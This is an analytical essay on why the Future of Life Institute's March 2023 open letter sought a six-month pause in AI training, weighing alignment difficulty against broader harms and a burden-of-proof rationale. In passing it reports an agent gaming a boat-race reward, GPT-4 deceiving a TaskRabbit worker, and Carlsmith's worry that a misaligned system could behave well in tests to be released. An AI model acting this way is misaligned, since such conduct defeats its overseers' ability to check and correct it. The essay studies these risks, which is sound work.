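# Why the March 2023 open letter asked for a six-month AI pause: alignment difficulty or broader harms

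## What the letter was and the possible explanations of its demand

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months or longer. GPT-4 was then the newest large language model (a program that learns from huge amounts of text to produce its own) from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. OpenAI had released it about a week before the letter's date, 22 March 2023. The signatories came to include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI scientists, along with Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari.

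The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that works against large-scale risks from technologies including AI, biotechnology and nuclear weapons. Five people founded it in 2014, among them the physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Reuters reported in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* (31 March 2023) that Musk's foundation was a major donor. The institute's staff wrote the letter after consulting Bengio, Russell and others. AI companies were in a commercial race at the time. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in late 2022, rivals had hurried out similar products, and by March both Microsoft and Google had their own chatbots.

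What the institute wanted stopped was *training*, the building of a model from data and computation. It did not ask for a stop to *deployment*, the release of a model for use. In the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), which appeared on 31 March, the staff explained that they had no quarrel with other AI research or with systems already on the market, and that the request concerned a very small number of companies. The number was small because of cost. The Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), a policy brief of 12 April, cites an estimate that OpenAI used about eight times as much computation to train GPT-4 as went into the next closest model. (It had to be an estimate, since OpenAI had not published the figure.)

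The letter does not define "more powerful than GPT-4", as Kahn (2023) pointed out in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* on the first day of coverage. The staff later answered that the total computation in a training run is a good proxy for power, so a pause could apply to runs above some threshold. The letter asked for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not act quickly. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts would write *shared safety protocols*, common rules for designing and developing advanced AI, and outside experts would audit them. None of the leading companies paused, and Aguirre (2024) wrote in *The Pause Letter*, on the first anniversary, that if anything they had sped up.

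The letter is dated 22 March, and the institute treats that as its publication date, but wide coverage began a week later, on Wednesday 29 March. Platformer's *The AI industry really should slow down a little* quotes a New York Times passage that gives that Wednesday as the day of release. An embargo probably explains the gap. The institute's staff wrote in their FAQ that people had shared the embargoed letter on social media too early, and that pranksters had added false names before the institute was ready to publish widely.

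Signature counts vary so much that a figure means little without its date. Kahn reported more than 1,100 on 29 March, and Reuters reported more than 1,800 on 31 March. That same day, the Future of Life Institute's FAQ listed over 1,800 chief executives and over 1,500 professors, while its newsletter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments!* (Akhil, 2023), put the total at over 30,000. The policy brief of 12 April gave a lower total of "over 20,000", and a PDF of the letter made on 5 May lists 27,565. In September, the institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) again gave "more than 30,000", and a 2026 copy of its web page for the letter shows 31,810. A count of over 50,000 has also appeared in print.

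Vetting may explain the dip, though this is a guess. Fortune (2023) reported that the institute was still checking new signatures on 30 March, so the early 30,000 could be the number of names submitted, and the April and May figures the number approved. The safest figure for the eventual total is a little over 30,000, compared with about a thousand when the first headlines appeared.

### Alignment, opacity and broader harms

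The tens of thousands of people who signed the letter may have had quite different reasons for backing its request, and those reasons are easy to confuse. The reason AI safety researchers discuss most is the problem of *alignment*, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, including in situations it was not trained on.

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) gives a small example. Researchers at OpenAI trained an agent, a program that learns by trial and error to collect points, to play a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. They wanted it to win races, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers had assumed that a high score would go along with finishing. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, timing each pass to hit them as they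 came back. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way round the track, yet it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players without needing to finish.

The agent was very good at what the researchers had measured, but that was not what they wanted. They concluded more generally that it is often hard or infeasible to specify exactly what we want an agent to do, so developers use proxies that are easy to measure, which usually works but sometimes goes badly wrong.

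*Alignment difficulty* is the claim that no known method would reliably align AI systems as capable as humans or more so. This is a much stronger claim than the boat example supports, because people could watch the screen, see that something silly was happening and change the training. The same OpenAI post lists possible remedies, such as having the agent imitate human players or letting people grade its behaviour, but says these may have shortcomings too. Those who believe in alignment difficulty worry about cases where people can't spot the problem by watching, because the system's work is too complicated for them to check or because the system behaves well under test and differently afterwards. They fear this would lead to *loss of control*, a state in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that shape important outcomes. Some of them think this would be an *existential risk*,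 a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future.

The claim that present models are *opaque*, meaning that developers cannot fully explain, predict or control them, is weaker and far more widely accepted. It is also distinct from the claim that alignment is difficult. Anyone who looked at the scoring rule could see why the boat circled, yet it was misaligned. Someone can also grant that nobody understands the inside of GPT-4 and still expect ordinary engineering, with more testing and slower releases, to deal with the problem. Plenty of signatories seem to have held roughly this view. Struckman and Kupiec (2023) collected the views of early expert signatories in *Why They’re Worried*, an MIT course paper that has not been peer reviewed. Everyone in their sample thought it dangerous to rush out models that nobody can interpret, while many were not chiefly worried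 about existential risk. Those signatories may still have thought alignment was hard, but their answers suggest that opacity was enough reason to sign.

In the following sections, *broader harms* are harms that could occur even if AI did exactly what its operators wanted: disinformation, job loss, power concentrated in a few companies, and *misuse*, which is deliberate harm done by people with the help of AI. Akhil gives an example of how misuse might happen, in which a model built to discover medicines was repurposed to find poisons and produced over 40,000 dangerous agents, including the nerve agent VX, in roughly six hours. The model did what its operators asked, so this was not a case of misalignment.

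Some cases are hard to classify as either alignment failures or broader harms. A chatbot that invents facts has, strictly speaking, an alignment fault, because it is not doing what its operators want, but most people would call the problem misinformation. An example the institute itself uses is also hard to classify. OpenAI had reported that GPT-4 tricked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring freelancers, into solving a puzzle that websites use to block bots. The FAQ cites this as something a person could prompt the model to do, which sounds like misuse, while the policy brief cites it as an instance of the system explicitly deceiving a human, which sounds more like a problem with the system.

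### Three explanations

One explanation is that the demand rested on alignment difficulty, and that nobody should build much more capable systems yet because nobody knew how to make them do what people intend. Another is that it rested on broader harms, such as propaganda and unemployment, which society needed time to prepare for. The third is that the institute wanted AI companies to bear the *burden of proof*, as drug manufacturers do. A manufacturer has to show that a new drug is acceptably safe before it can be sold, without regulators first having to prove that it is harmful. On this explanation, the institute wanted a pause because nobody could show that the next AI systems would be safe and the companies were racing to build them anyway.

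A thought experiment helps to separate these explanations. Suppose that in March 2023 every laboratory had received a method that actually made AI systems of any capability pursue what their operators intended. If the reason for the pause was alignment difficulty, the method would have removed the case for it. If the reason was broader harms, the case would have remained and might have grown stronger, since a model that reliably does what its operator intends is more useful to a propagandist. If the reason was burden of proof, the case would have depended on whether the laboratories could demonstrate to outsiders that the method worked.

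No such method turned up, so the evidence has to be less direct. Reasons that concern what a system might pursue by itself, rather than what people might do with it, would support the alignment difficulty explanation. A restriction on training would also support it, because a system that resists correction is dangerous once built, whether or not anybody sells it. So would a condition that tied the end of the pause to progress in alignment research. A fixed term of a few months would count against this explanation, unless the people who chose the term meant it as a first instalment.

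If broader harms motivated the letter, we would expect talk of damage that is already visible and remedies such as labelling AI-made content, making companies liable and helping displaced workers. The institute's newsletter of 31 March closely fits this explanation. In it, Akhil lists bias, misinformation, autonomous weapons, theft of intellectual property, and effects on jobs and the environment, and gives the key message as "Our societies need time to adapt." The newsletter's case for the pause does not use the word "alignment". But this explanation does not easily explain why the institute left models already on the market out of the pause, since they could do much of that damage.

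For burden of proof, the telling evidence would be a standard that developers must meet before they go on, together with a certain indifference about *which* harm is in question. The policy brief has this: the staff wrote that they wanted a pause until the laboratories had protocols to ensure that their systems were safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Aguirre argued along the same lines a year later, when he wrote that the researchers building these systems do not know what capabilities or risks the next generation will have. An argument of this kind needs only opacity and a race. It can therefore appeal to people who think alignment difficulty is overblown, and the race does real work in it, since a company that would like to stop and check may fear that its rivals won't. (The institute's staff believed that the companies would privately welcome a pause for this reason.)

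But the burden of proof can't fully explain the letter's request, because nobody demands proof beyond a reasonable doubt before a company trains a spam filter. Alignment difficulty, the broader harms, or both must make the stakes look high enough to justify such a strict standard. So the explanations don't strictly exclude one another, and the useful question is how much each one mattered, and to whom.

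A document's reasons, its drafters' reasons and its signatories' reasons can all differ without anybody being dishonest. People who draft an open letter want signatures, so they naturally choose reasons that many readers already accept. Their own strongest reason may be one that fewer readers share, and they may give it elsewhere. For instance, in the institute's next newsletter, *Don't Look Up!* (Jones, 2023) reported that Tegmark had written in Time magazine about the existential threat from "unaligned super-intelligence". Within weeks, the institute had given its subscribers two rather different impressions of the problem.

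Apart from the few people the institute consulted, signatories had no hand in the text and learned of it only when asked to sign, according to the institute's FAQ. The staff also acknowledged there that not all signatories agreed with the institute "a hundred percent". A person might sign to get regulators' attention, or to give cautious developers an excuse to slow down, without expecting or even wanting a pause. The researchers cited in its notes had even less connection to the letter, since citing a paper doesn't require its author's consent. Tegmark told Reuters that citing researchers "doesn't mean they're endorsing the letter", only that the institute took them to endorse the particular sentence.

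## The reasons stated in the letter's text

The Future of Life Institute's letter is about 600 words long, excluding notes and signatures. The drafters give their reasons in two paragraphs, totaling fewer than 300 words, before demanding a pause in a sentence that begins with "Therefore."

The drafters first claim that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose "profound risks to society and humanity". This wording is broad enough that people worried about propaganda's effects on society and people worried about humanity's extinction can both agree with it. In support, the drafters cite twelve books and papers, along with two press articles in which Sam Altman of OpenAI admitted he was a little scared and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, urged caution.

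The drafters next quote principle 20 of the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), a list of 23 guidelines from a conference that year. It says that advanced AI could be a profound change in the history of life on Earth, and that people should plan for it with matching care and resources. When Conn (2017) introduced this principle on the institute's website, in *Preparing for the Biggest Change in Human History*, she compared advanced AI to the intentional use of fire, the invention of agriculture and the industrial revolution. The comparison is about the size of the change, and it would hold even if the machines were perfectly obedient. The drafters do not quote principle 10, Value Alignment, under which the goals of highly autonomous systems should be assured to "align with human values throughout their operation", or principle 21, which is about catastrophic and existential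 risks.

They then complain that nobody is doing this planning, and that AI laboratories are instead in an "out-of-control race" to build and release increasingly capable "digital minds" that nobody, including their creators, can "understand, predict, or reliably control". The complaint about a race concerns incentives and doesn't depend on any view about alignment. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, one of the twelve works the letter cites, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) warn that competition over AI may discourage safety precautions and make coordination harder. They mainly mean competition between countries, though they also discuss races between a state and a company.

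The letter's claim about digital minds is mostly that they are opaque. The words "understand" and "predict" concern what developers know about their models. OpenAI still used the heading "Intellect we don't fully understand" in a September 2026 essay. That essay also mentions "technical solutions to alignment", so a piece for general readers can raise both opacity and alignment. "Reliably control" goes further than opacity, and how much further matters a good deal for the letter's meaning.

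### The four questions and who should answer them

The drafters begin the second paragraph by claiming that AI is becoming human-competitive at general tasks, citing two papers on what GPT-4 can do. They then ask the reader four questions.

The letter asks whether we should "let machines flood our information channels with propaganda and untruth". This is a broader harm, although propaganda and untruth are different problems. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) puts them in separate categories. Disinformation campaigns count as malicious use, because somebody wants the model to produce lies. Ordinary falsehoods arise partly because the statistical methods behind language models are poor at telling true statements from false ones. Inventing facts is strictly an alignment fault, so only propaganda is purely a broader harm.

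The question "Should we automate away all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones?" also concerns a broader harm, and it assumes that the technology works. Few employers would replace their staff with systems that ignore instructions, so success in alignment would probably make mass automation more likely. The evidence cited is much milder than the question. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) estimated that language models could affect at least a tenth of the work tasks of around 80% of US workers, and at least half of the tasks of about 19%. But a task counts as affected if a model, or software that uses one, could save a worker time on it. The researchers did not separate tools that help workers from tools that replace them, or predict how fast firms would adopt either. They expected the economic effects to keep growing even if all development of new capabilities stopped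 at once, which complicates citing the paper in favour of a pause.

The question of whether to develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us" is harder to classify, because the letter doesn't explain how the replacement would happen. AI systems might take over while pursuing goals nobody meant to give them, which would be an alignment failure. Or people might hand over more and more decisions because machines do the work better and more cheaply, until humans have little influence left, even though every machine does what its owner asks. *Outsmart* suggests a contest between people and machines, while *obsolete* suggests the gradual handover, since things usually become obsolete when people prefer something else.

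The last of the letter's four questions is whether we should "risk loss of control of our civilization." It is the closest to what alignment researchers fear, and the only one phrased in terms of risk. The others are about whether we should let something happen, automate something or develop something, as if people could see the outcome and decide whether to choose it. Those who believe alignment is difficult worry that people trying to build something useful might get an outcome they did not choose.

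The drafters don't answer these four questions, but write that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". This objection is about who decides, and it would apply even if the tech leaders were right about everything. It doesn't clearly favour caution either, because an elected parliament could consider the same questions and tell the laboratories to continue. A parliament's approval would not make the system safer, so it would not address the concern of someone whose main fear is misaligned AI.

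### The demand for confidence first

The demand rests most directly on a principle that follows the complaint about tech leaders, which is that developers should not build powerful AI systems until there is confidence that the effects will be good and the risks "manageable". The letter adds that this confidence must be well justified and must increase with the size of a system's potential effects, which keeps the principle from applying to low-impact systems such as spam filters. The principle is almost an outright statement of the burden of proof explanation.

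The letter's standard is wider than alignment. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021), which the drafters also cite, distinguishes the challenge of "making AI go well", which includes making its effects just and fair, from the narrower challenge of making AI systems behave as their designers intend. Carlsmith points out that designers' intentions might not be good. A perfectly aligned system used by a propagandist would fail the letter's test because its effects would not be positive. A badly aligned system would probably fail it too, since it is hard to be confident about the effects of a system that may not do what anyone wants. Alignment is therefore one of several things a developer would have to show, and the drafters don't single it out.

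The drafters then use OpenAI's own words to argue for the pause. *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI's statement about AI systems that are generally smarter than humans, said that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and that the most advanced developers might need to agree to limit how fast they increase the computing power they use. The drafters agree and write, "That point is now."

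OpenAI discussed alignment more directly elsewhere in the same statement. It wrote that it would need new alignment techniques as its models became more powerful, and that a misaligned superintelligent system could do grievous harm to the world. In a parenthesis, it gave two separate reasons for slowing down at critical moments. Developers might need to do so to solve technical alignment problems, but even if they didn't, slowing down might be important to give society time to adapt.

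The letter includes none of this, and it quotes Asilomar Principle 20 rather than the principle on alignment. Both choices have simpler explanations than a wish to avoid the subject. Principle 20 is so general that hardly anyone could object to it. In the OpenAI passage that the letter quotes, a leading developer accepted in principle that limits on training might be necessary, which supported the letter's request for such limits.

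After the demand, the letter returns to its reasons only briefly. It describes the pause as a step back from a race to "ever-larger unpredictable black-box models with emergent capabilities", which repeats the concern about opacity. Emergent capabilities are abilities that appear as models grow without anyone having designed them. The closing lines are about giving society a chance to adapt, and about other technologies with potentially catastrophic effects that society has paused. The examples in the notes are human cloning, changes to the human germline, eugenics and gain-of-function research, in which scientists give pathogens new or stronger abilities. None of these is dangerous because it might pursue goals of its own. Gain-of-function research comes closest, since a virus can keep spreading after it escapes, and Carlsmith thinks an escaped engineered virus is a better comparison for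 misaligned AI than a plane crash.

### "Aligned", "alignment" and "control"

The word "alignment" appears only in the letter's notes, in the titles of two cited works, Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem* (2020) and Richard Ngo's *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective* (2022). The body uses "aligned" once, as the sixth of eight adjectives in a sentence urging developers to refocus their research on making "today's" systems "more accurate, safe, interpretable, transparent, robust, aligned, trustworthy, and loyal". The letter's one explicit mention of alignment therefore concerns existing models, not the future models the pause would have covered.

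Related words are just as rare. "Misaligned" and "extinction" do not appear at all. "Superintelligence" appears only in a cited title, and "existential" only in cited titles and signatories' affiliations. But "society" appears four times in the body of the letter.

Counting words can mislead, though, because an institute writing for the general public has good reason to avoid jargon. A *loyal* system presumably serves the people it works for, which is close to what *aligned* means. More importantly, the drafters may have expressed the alignment worry through the word "control". They use it three times in the body, to describe an "out-of-control" race, digital minds that nobody can "reliably control", and the risk that we lose control of our civilization.

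There is a fairly good case that "reliably control" means alignment in plainer words. Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019), which the drafters cite, is subtitled *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, so the vocabulary was familiar in the field. The logic also works in one direction. Developers who could reliably make a system do what they intend could presumably control it, so if nobody can reliably control these systems, nobody can reliably align them. Together with the drafters' claim that AI is becoming human-competitive, this reading brings the letter very close to asserting that alignment is difficult.

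But control is a broader idea than alignment. Carlsmith describes three ways to prevent an AI system from seeking power that its designers never meant it to have: shaping its objectives, limiting its capabilities and controlling its circumstances. To illustrate the last, he imagines hiring a contractor, Bob, who only wants money for himself. This can work out fine, because the employer pays Bob for the work, keeps him away from the company's bank account and relies on the law to discourage theft. Bob's goals differ from his employer's, yet the employer has the situation under control. (Carlsmith's worry is that such arrangements fail if Bob is much better at hacking or at avoiding detection than the employer expects.)

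A system can also fail its operators without being misaligned. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI that tries to make money on the stock market, as its designer wants, but lacks the competence to do so and loses money on a wrong prediction. A reader who thought of chatbots making this sort of mistake could sincerely agree that nobody can reliably control them, yet have no opinion about machines that pursue their own goals.

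"Loss of control of our civilization" is vaguer still, because it doesn't specify who or what would gain control. The preceding question, about minds that replace us, suggests AI systems. But citizens could also lose control to governments or companies that use AI, even if the AI obeys its operators. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe how AI surveillance increases a state's power over the individuals within its borders, and how the largest technology companies already put governments in a difficult position.

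The two phrases state the alignment worry, but so loosely that people who believe only that AI systems are opaque, or who mainly fear concentrated power, can accept them too. The letter also gives no argument that alignment is hard.

Carlsmith's report shows what such an argument involves. Developers using current methods don't write a system's goals into it directly. They search for a system that scores well on some test, which may have learned a goal other than the intended one that happened to go along with a good score. For example, suppose developers train an AI to reach the exits of mazes, and every exit in training has a green arrow beside it. The AI may learn to look for green arrows, and the developers would notice only in a maze where the arrow is somewhere else.

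More testing may not solve the problem if the system is capable enough, because a system that understands its situation and has the wrong goal may have reason to behave well in tests in order to be released. Trial and error, which made planes and bridges safe, also becomes much riskier if a single failure might spread and resist correction. Carlsmith lists opacity as another difficulty, but doesn't consider it the fundamental one. Even if people understood on some level how such a system worked, they might still be unable to predict an agent that thinks far better than they do.

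The letter includes only one part of this argument, the opacity of AI systems. The omission is understandable in a text of 600 words, and the argument leaves room for doubt anyway. Carlsmith judged that fully preventing misaligned power-seeking in advanced systems would be very difficult, especially with current methods, but he put the chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070 at only about 5%. He later raised that estimate to more than 10%.

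### The twelve cited works

In the letter's first note, the drafters cite twelve works in support of their claim of "profound risks". Besides those already mentioned, the works are Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (in its 2016 edition), Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017), *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022) by Cohen and colleagues, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) by Bender, Gebru and colleagues, and *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), a guide to risk analysis by Hendrycks and Mazeika.

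- Aligning or controlling advanced AI (six works): Bostrom, Carlsmith, Christian, Cohen and colleagues, Ngo, Russell
- Advanced AI and its risks more generally (two): Hendrycks and Mazeika, Tegmark
- Harms from language models, or their effects on jobs (three): Bender and colleagues, Eloundou and colleagues, Weidinger and colleagues
- Present-day AI as a contributor to existential risk (one): Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen

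Eight of the twelve are therefore mainly about advanced AI, and on a strict count, six or seven of those are mainly about alignment. Hendrycks and Mazeika, motivated by existential risk, apply concepts from risk analysis and systems safety to AI research in general. Tegmark's book is borderline. Its subtitle, *Being Human in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, suggests a wider subject, but Carlsmith lists it with Bostrom's and Russell's books among earlier discussions of alignment problems.

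The cited works on language models address different risks. Weidinger and colleagues list 21, including discrimination, leaks of private data, fraud and worse jobs, and explicitly exclude any that depend on superintelligence. The letter's drafters cited both kinds of research for the same sentence, which fits their choice of the broad phrase "society and humanity".

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's paper fits neither group, and it gives a reason not to treat existential risk and misalignment as the same subject. They argue that AI can act as a *risk factor*, something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely without being one itself. The standard example is a war between great powers, which might push the countries involved towards nuclear or biological weapons. If AI intensified the rivalry between such countries, it could raise existential risk while doing exactly what each government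 wanted. Their position paper proposes such pathways without measuring them, but it means that a signatory could fear for humanity's survival without thinking about alignment.

The letter's notes focus more on advanced AI than its body does. The body has two questions about propaganda and jobs and two about replacement and loss of control, while the note lists eight works on advanced AI and three on language models and jobs. This suggests that the drafters took the dangers of advanced AI seriously as a reason for concern, and that they did not hide the alignment literature from readers who checked.

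The list of cited works is much weaker evidence of how the drafters ranked their reasons. It is alphabetical, and counting its entries gives a paper on one technical problem the same weight as a survey of 21 risks. Tegmark is the institute's president, so the list would probably have included his book anyway. The drafters also attached the note to the claim that AI *can* pose profound risks, not to the claim that laboratories should therefore stop training. Several of the works support the first claim without addressing the second, and some of the cited researchers objected to the letter.

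The available literature may explain much of the imbalance. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen wrote in 2022 that misaligned AI was among the risks existential risk researchers discussed most, and that studies of present-day AI harms rarely, if ever, considered threats to humanity's existence. A year later, anyone who needed references for "profound risks to society and humanity" would have had to take most of the ones about humanity from writers on misalignment, even if they were mainly worried about something else themselves.

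## Whether those reasons support a halt to training

The word "Therefore" connects the drafters' worries to a particular request, but a reader can share the worries without accepting the request. Someone who fears propaganda might want stricter rules for political advertising and have no opinion about the size of OpenAI's next model. Besides the six-month pause, the Future of Life Institute wanted companies and outside experts to write safety protocols during the pause, and faster work on seven governance measures alongside it. Several of these requests would help with more than one worry, but most fit one worry best.

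| Request | Worry it best addresses | How it would help |
|---|---|---|
| Stop training but leave deployment alone | Loss of control, misuse of leaked models | Nobody can steal or lose control of a model that doesn't exist |
| Stop only models more powerful than GPT-4 | Opacity | Bigger models may have abilities that nobody predicted |
| Pause for at least six months | The race between companies | Rivals get time to agree on common rules |
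| Make the pause public and verifiable, and include all key actors | The race between companies | Each company can check that the others have stopped |
| Write audited protocols that make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt" | Any harm (burden of proof) | Developers have to show that a system is safe |
| Have governments impose a moratorium if companies don't act quickly | The race, decisions by unelected tech leaders | A company gains nothing by refusing |
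| Set up regulatory authorities for AI | Any harm | Somebody has the job of enforcing rules |
| Track highly capable systems and large pools of computing power | Loss of control, misuse | Governments know who is able to train giant models |
| Watermark AI output and record where content comes from | Disinformation, leaked models | People can tell real material from synthetic |
| Build up auditing and certification | Any harm (burden of proof) | Outsiders check what developers claim |
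| Create liability for harm caused by AI | Broader harms | Victims can sue, so carelessness costs money |
| Fund technical AI safety research | Alignment | Researchers look for methods that work |
| Build institutions to cope with economic and political disruption | Job loss, threats to democracy | Workers and voters get some protection |

Of the seven governance measures in the table's last rows, only the funding for technical safety research is plainly about alignment, and even that research covers other problems, such as protecting models against attack. Watermarking addresses disinformation, and institutions for handling economic disruption address job loss. Liability works well for harms that happen one at a time, because a court can award damages after each, but it would be useless after a permanent loss of control.

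The institute's policy brief of 12 April also made seven recommendations. Judging by the list in Stein-Perlman's *FLI report* (2023), a forum post about the brief, they are nearly the same as the letter's seven, and alignment research is still just one of them. The institute now wanted governments to regulate access to computing power as well as track it, and it gave leaked models a separate recommendation. The only measure in the letter with no counterpart in the brief is the creation of institutions to deal with economic and political disruption. This hints that job loss mattered less to the institute than the letter's question about automating all the jobs suggests, although the change may only mean that a different department handles unemployment.

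Governments could carry out every measure on the list while the laboratories kept training. A pause adds time, so the case for it depends on whether the next models would bring dangers that the other measures could not keep up with.

### If alignment had been solved

Even if every laboratory had a method for making AI do what its operators intend, propaganda and job loss would still be real worries. But GPT-4 could already cause some of both, and the proposed pause would have left it on sale.

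Within days, critics on AI safety forums objected that most of the letter's four questions are about deployment. A model that stays on a company's servers does not flood information channels, and it does not replace workers until an employer uses it.

In a comment on Scott Aaronson's blog post about the letter, *If AI scaling is to be shut down, let it be for a coherent reason* (2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak said it would make more sense to restrict the deployment of current models before restricting the development of future ones. Current models might already be doing harm, and outsiders can check what a company sells much more easily than what it trains. Limiting deployment would also slow training, because a company that could not sell its models would have far less reason to pay for training them.

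Another commenter, Corey, compared AI to drugs. Few rules stop researchers from experimenting with dangerous compounds in a test tube, but a company has to pass safety evaluations before it gives a new treatment to the public. Under similar rules, OpenAI could build and test GPT-5 as it liked, but would have to convince a panel of experts before selling it. A third, Alexis Hunt, imagined an engineer who lets an AI check the plans for a building, which later collapses because the AI missed a flaw. A more capable AI makes this shortcut more tempting, but Hunt thought regulators should respond to the engineer's failure to check the plans, and that it was not coherent to regulate the scale of AI models.

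The forum critics also complained that the drafters never connect their questions to the next model. They argued that GPT-5 was unlikely to take truck drivers' jobs, and that if the drafters believed it might outsmart and replace humanity, they should have opposed training it even after six months.

It is also doubtful that a pause in training would reduce the broader harms much. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*, welcomed the letter but expected the pause itself to do little. Laboratories could still gather data, refine their existing models and connect them to other software. Less than two weeks after releasing GPT-4, OpenAI gave it plug-ins that let it use outside services. These made the model more useful, for both good and harmful purposes, without a new giant training run.

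The argument that stronger models would make every harm on the list worse supports a pause only if the step from GPT-4 to its successor matters a lot compared with what people would do with GPT-4 anyway. A more capable model probably would write better propaganda and do more people's jobs, but the letter gives no reason to think the difference would be that large.

A better reply is Mowshowitz's argument that training is the most promising point at which governments can limit AI, because it is slow and expensive and requires specialised equipment, expertise and good data. A rogue group could do everything after training comparatively easily on its own. He saw little hope of controlling what people build on top of GPT-4, and almost none for Llama, a Meta model whose weights had already leaked.

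If he is right, someone who feared only propaganda could still sensibly want to restrict training, since nobody can recall a model once copies are circulating. This weakens the call for a halt to training as evidence for the alignment difficulty explanation, because a halt fits the fear of people who ignore the rules as well as the fear of machines that resist correction. The argument is weaker for a model like GPT-4, which OpenAI kept on its own servers and could withdraw or limit.

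Mowshowitz was very confident that the drafters had deliberately combined the two kinds of danger, because a pause in training was the only readily available way to prepare for either. The host's notes to a later podcast interview with him, *Should we halt progress in AI?*, give a more tactical motive, to attract more signatures. Some supporters saw nothing wrong with that. In a discussion under Stein-Perlman's *FLI open letter* (2023), Greg Colbourn wrote that a global majority needed to back a moratorium, but that extinction risk did not have to be everyone's reason.

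Another argument is that delay gives society time to adapt. The Future of Life Institute put a version of it at the front of the policy brief, quoting Professor Peter Stone. He thought it was worth getting a little experience of how AI systems "can be used and misused" before racing to build the next one. His point does link the harms of deployment to a pause in training, because people learn from a released model and have to start again if its successor arrives before they have learned much.

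The broader harms somewhat support a halt in training, mainly because models are hard to control once they exist. They would more strongly support limits on release, which the letter did not request.

### If alignment had been the only worry

If instead unsolved alignment were the only problem with AI, watermarks and help for displaced workers would not belong in the letter. The halt to training would make good sense, because a misaligned system might be dangerous before anyone released it.

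The six months would be much harder to explain, since nobody had grounds to expect a solution by September. Yevgeny Liokumovich, a signatory who commented on Aaronson's post, accepted this. He thought six months was too short for significant progress on alignment but might be long enough for a breakthrough in cooperation between laboratories. If they stopped in spite of strong financial reasons to carry on, everyone would know that stopping was possible. They could use the time to agree on how to choose independent oversight committees, and to lobby for laws and international agreements that would punish anyone who broke ranks. (He himself thought humanity could afford to wait 10 to 20 years.)

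Mowshowitz defended the length in much the same way. He valued the pause almost entirely for the precedent, and thought it unlikely that a GPT-5 then in training would be close to an existential threat. OpenAI could spend the six months improving GPT-4 and then train a better GPT-5 as a result. But he argued that anyone who wants laboratories to coordinate later should get them to start early, because waiting until it is clearly not too early means waiting until it is too late. Damian, another commenter on Aaronson's blog, compared this to testing a sprinkler system before the building is on fire.

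This defence reconciles the six months with a fear of misaligned AI by treating the pause as a rehearsal. However, Chris Leong reported a worry in Stein-Perlman's thread that if nothing bad happened afterwards, the public might conclude that the pause's advocates had raised a false alarm.

Because the letter asked for a pause of "at least" six months, a signatory who thinks that reliable methods are decades away can read the request as the start of an indefinite pause, and several people defended the letter on that basis. The Future of Life Institute's staff did not hold to this reading very firmly. Their FAQ described the request as a pause "for 6 months", without "at least", and the title of their September press release, *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023), implies that the pause had a fixed end. In the release, the staff pointed to a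 stronger draft AI law in the EU, hearings in the US Congress and emergency meetings at the White House, which are signs of progress in government rather than in alignment research.

The letter also does not make the end of the pause depend on alignment research. It says laboratories and experts should use the time to develop and implement protocols, but it does not explicitly say that training must stay paused until they have done so.

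Six months doesn't suit lawmakers much better. Hunt, who cared about regulation and thought an appeal to alignment would be worse than useless to a policymaker, would have chosen 18 months, which seemed long enough for a government to work out a response and short enough to force one. Henry Kautz, a computer scientist who opposed the letter, feared that a government-run moratorium would last longer than six months, spread beyond language models, and lead to years of lost funding while China kept going. Aaronson read the letter as a request mainly to OpenAI and perhaps Google, with governments as a secondary audience. Six months seems to suit the companies best, since a handful of them might conceivably agree to stop for that long.

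Even someone worried only about alignment might hesitate to ask for a longer pause. Companies can keep buying chips while training is paused, and the chips keep improving, so the first big training run afterwards could produce a sudden jump in capability. Researchers would then have fewer intermediate systems to learn from. Mowshowitz took this concern seriously for long pauses but did not think it mattered much over six months.

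The threshold fits alignment difficulty only loosely. GPT-4 was simply the most powerful model available, and the drafters do not claim that a system slightly beyond it would escape human control. People who care mainly about alignment might prefer to save a pause until dangerous systems are close, because researchers would then have more relevant models to study, but nobody knows when that will be. A limit on the size of training runs would also leave laboratories free to look for ways to get more from the same amount of computation, and a pause might even encourage them to.

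### Whether anyone could prove a system safe

The protocols were meant to ensure that any system following them is "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Proof beyond a reasonable doubt is the standard for a criminal conviction. In a note, the Future of Life Institute claims there is ample legal precedent and gives one example, the OECD's AI principles, which require that AI systems "function appropriately and do not pose unreasonable safety risk".

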